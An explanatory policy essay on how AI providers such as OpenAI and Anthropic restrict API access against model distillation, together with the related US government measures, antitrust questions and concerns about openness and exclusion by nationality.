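Mistakes in identity verification can be hard to correct. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a language mismatch in the document scan had locked their verification. They were told that customers could not retry and that support staff could not reset the check. The customer could keep using the models already available to them. Some developers also dislike giving an outside company their ID and a face scan.

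Anthropic decides who gets access partly by location and ownership. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic explains that companies from restricted regions had continued to use its services through subsidiaries in other countries, so it extended its ban to those subsidiaries. The new rule covers organizations more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). A Singapore company with a Chinese majority owner would lose access even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore.

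Enforcement depends largely on Anthropic. According to Free Press Journal, Chinese companies that get around the rule breach Anthropic's terms of service but reportedly don't break American or Chinese law.

Anthropic has also used account age to introduce a rule gradually. It applied its check on edited conversations first to new accounts and later to everyone using its newest models, which gave developers with older accounts time to adapt their software. A permanent rule based on account age would be harder to defend, since start-ups open new accounts for innocent reasons. The check also covers customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a copier can't avoid it by buying access to the same model from another seller.

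The strictest access control is a list of approved users. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to 40 organizations in the United States and the United Kingdom that supply technology for critical infrastructure. It did so because Mythos was good at finding security flaws, not to prevent copying. Even a short list needs good security. Also in April, Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorized people had obtained access, according to ASIS International. The outside evaluators who now work inside OpenAI and Anthropic have even deeper access, under individual agreements.

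### When copying moves to another provider

Suppose three equally good models, A, B and C, cost a copier 10, 6 and 3 cents per useful answer, so the copier uses C. If provider A improves its defenses until each answer costs 30 cents, the copier still pays 3 cents. If provider C raises the cost of its answers to 9 cents, the copier switches to B and pays 6. Only the cheapest source determines what the copier pays, so A's customers could put up with strict conditions that don't make copying any more expensive.

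In practice, some models are better than others, and a copier may pay more to copy a better one. The provider of the best model therefore has the most to gain from its own defenses, but only while its model remains the best.

Something like this may have happened in late 2026. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Moonshot began learning from Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. A person familiar with Moonshot said that Google's and Meta's latest releases were attractive substitutes, but that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work.

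Z.AI also missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. A source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) blamed the delay partly on safeguards against distillation. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters.

These accounts are the best public evidence that defenses at two providers can slow a competitor, but they come from a few anonymous people. Someone inside a late project might rather blame American restrictions than the project's own mistakes. New limits on overseas computing may cause further delays, which would make the effect of safeguards harder to measure.

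Copying can also continue without access to an American provider. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an analysis which found that after a few companies extract abilities, other Chinese labs adopt them through those companies' open models and published techniques. API restrictions can't stop labs from learning from models that are already free to download.

### Sharing information between providers

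Providers can respond to this movement by warning each other. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of advanced models, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. The agreement is voluntary. A year later, the Forum's *Progress Update* emphasized biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to detect unauthorized distillation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*.

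If one provider discovers a network of fraudulent accounts, the others can look for the same network before it collects much from them. In the earlier example, this raises the cost of using B and C as well as A.

But companies do not have to act on a warning, and providers outside the Forum may never receive it. Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's models, among others, even though Google takes part in the exchange.

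Competition law is another obstacle. Just Security cites an April report by Bloomberg that the companies shared little about distillation because they were unsure what the law allowed. According to the Just Security essay, exchanging narrow security information would probably be legal, but cautious company lawyers will slow it down until the government gives clearer guidance. Cybersecurity offers a precedent, since two federal agencies declared in 2014 that antitrust law should not stand in the way of legitimate sharing about it, and Congress wrote protection for that sharing into law the following year. In September 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported an attempt to create an exemption for AI.

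The September advisory also called for more sharing, but SecureWorld notes that the agencies didn't say who would organize it or what legal protection companies would have.

An antitrust exemption would need careful limits. Two providers can exchange signs of a fraudulent account network without harming their honest customers. But if they agreed to stop selling log-probabilities, or to set the same conditions for reasoning traces, customers would have no alternative provider. Such an agreement would be the most effective way to keep copiers from switching providers, but also the most harmful to competition.

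### What the US government requires

The White House issued NSTM-4, its memorandum on distillation, on April 23, 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* records that it went to the heads of executive departments and agencies. The administration promised to tell American companies about foreign distillation campaigns, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. It did not tell providers which outputs to offer or whom to verify.

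None of the later federal measures in the table sets general rules for API design either.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Status | Effect on API design |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | April | Policy memorandum | None required |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Introduced in April | Bill, not yet law in mid-November | None; would identify and possibly punish copiers |
| NSPM-11 | June | Presidential directive to agencies | No general rules; voluntary partnerships with companies |
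| NSA, CISA and FBI advisory | September | Advice | Recommends monitoring, rate limits and altered replies |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | October | Bill | Would create voluntary standards |
| Commerce Department rule | In effect from November 19 | Binding | None; restricts chips in overseas data centers |

The Model Theft Act would require the government to identify within 180 days who has carried out extraction attacks and to publish a list of the attackers. The president could then choose whether to freeze their property. As of November 15, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass the bill. Just Security supports it partly because an official assessment could show how much each Chinese lab depends on distillation, which outsiders can't currently tell.

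The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs defense, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" against distillation and other threats. The passage closest to API design covers the government's own contracts. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can degrade or materially change an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Ordinary businesses have no such clause to protect them from the altered replies that the September advisory recommends sending to suspected copiers.

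The AI Cyber Defense Act would direct NIST, the federal standards agency, to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between developers of open models. That definition could influence API design more than anything in the table, because companies often follow voluntary federal standards.

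The Commerce Department's binding rule concerns hardware. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, explains that suppliers of American chips to a foreign data center need an export license if the center gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100s. A company could comply with the rule and still copy a model through its API, and a provider could return full logits to every user without breaking it.

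The government has been slower to punish individual companies. By June, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. Stan (2026) reports in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. IAPS argues that the April memorandum needs specific ways to hold copiers accountable. But a listing may not be enough. Zhipu, now also known as Z.AI, has been on the Entity List since January 2025, yet the September advisory accuses it of distilling GPT-5.5.

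### Competition

A provider that decides who may see its model's reasoning also has some power over who can build a rival. Supporters of restrictions openly want to preserve a lead. Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson that copying could let other countries stay six to 12 months behind the United States for 5 to 10 percent of the cost. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the whole campaign against distillation as technology control, driven by American unease about China's open models.

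Defenders can reply that tiers stop a rival from learning from one company's answers, not from training a model in other ways. Just Security adds that the alleged campaigns used fraudulent accounts and that the government has its own interest in keeping American AI abilities out of China's military. It also argues that copyright owners who object to how American labs gathered their data can sue in American courts.

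These replies justify stopping fraud, but they don't justify refusing log-probabilities to a start-up because it sells a competing product, or approving only researchers who are unlikely to criticize the provider. A provider could make such decisions less likely by publishing its conditions for access, applying them to everyone and letting someone outside the company hear appeals.

### Openness

Distillation has also helped people who can't afford to train a large model from scratch. The Decoder cites Stanford University's Alpaca as an early demonstration that a cheap model could learn from another model's outputs. A policy that treats all such training as an attack would include academic work like Alpaca.

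The Frontier Model Forum thinks restrictions should leave room for authorized distillation. Its *Issue Brief* (2026) says it aims to raise awareness of the danger without discouraging legitimate uses. This only partly helps researchers, who still need permission from a company that may not want to give it. A provider could routinely grant permission to small academic projects that accept a limit on the number of model responses and promise to publish their results.

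The objection applies much more to text and reasoning, which a student model can learn from, than to the combination of log-probabilities and logit bias, because few open projects have any use for another model's output layer.

### Exclusion by nationality

Several access restrictions depend on where customers come from or who owns their company. Anthropic excludes organizations with Chinese majority owners, and OpenAI verifies people only if a supported country issued their ID. The AI Cyber Defense Act would define an "entity of concern" as any foreign person or organization headquartered in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or acting under the direction of a company based there. A professor in Beijing who wants to measure how well a model translates medical terms would fall under the same rules as a company copying the model, but someone based in Canada who copied it would not.

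Anthropic replies that companies controlled by authoritarian governments can face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their intentions. This is a serious reason to keep such companies away from the most powerful models, but a less convincing reason to withhold a short list of log-probabilities, which adds little to the text that the same government could obtain anyway.

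A rule based on conduct would be fairer than one based on nationality. The Model Theft Act comes closer to such a rule, since the government would have to find that a company had carried out attacks before punishing it. But such findings take months, and a provider has to decide within minutes whether to open an account. Nationality is quick to check, but it only roughly predicts what a customer will do. A provider that uses it for its most sensitive tiers could still let excluded researchers apply individually, perhaps through a university that vouches for them.
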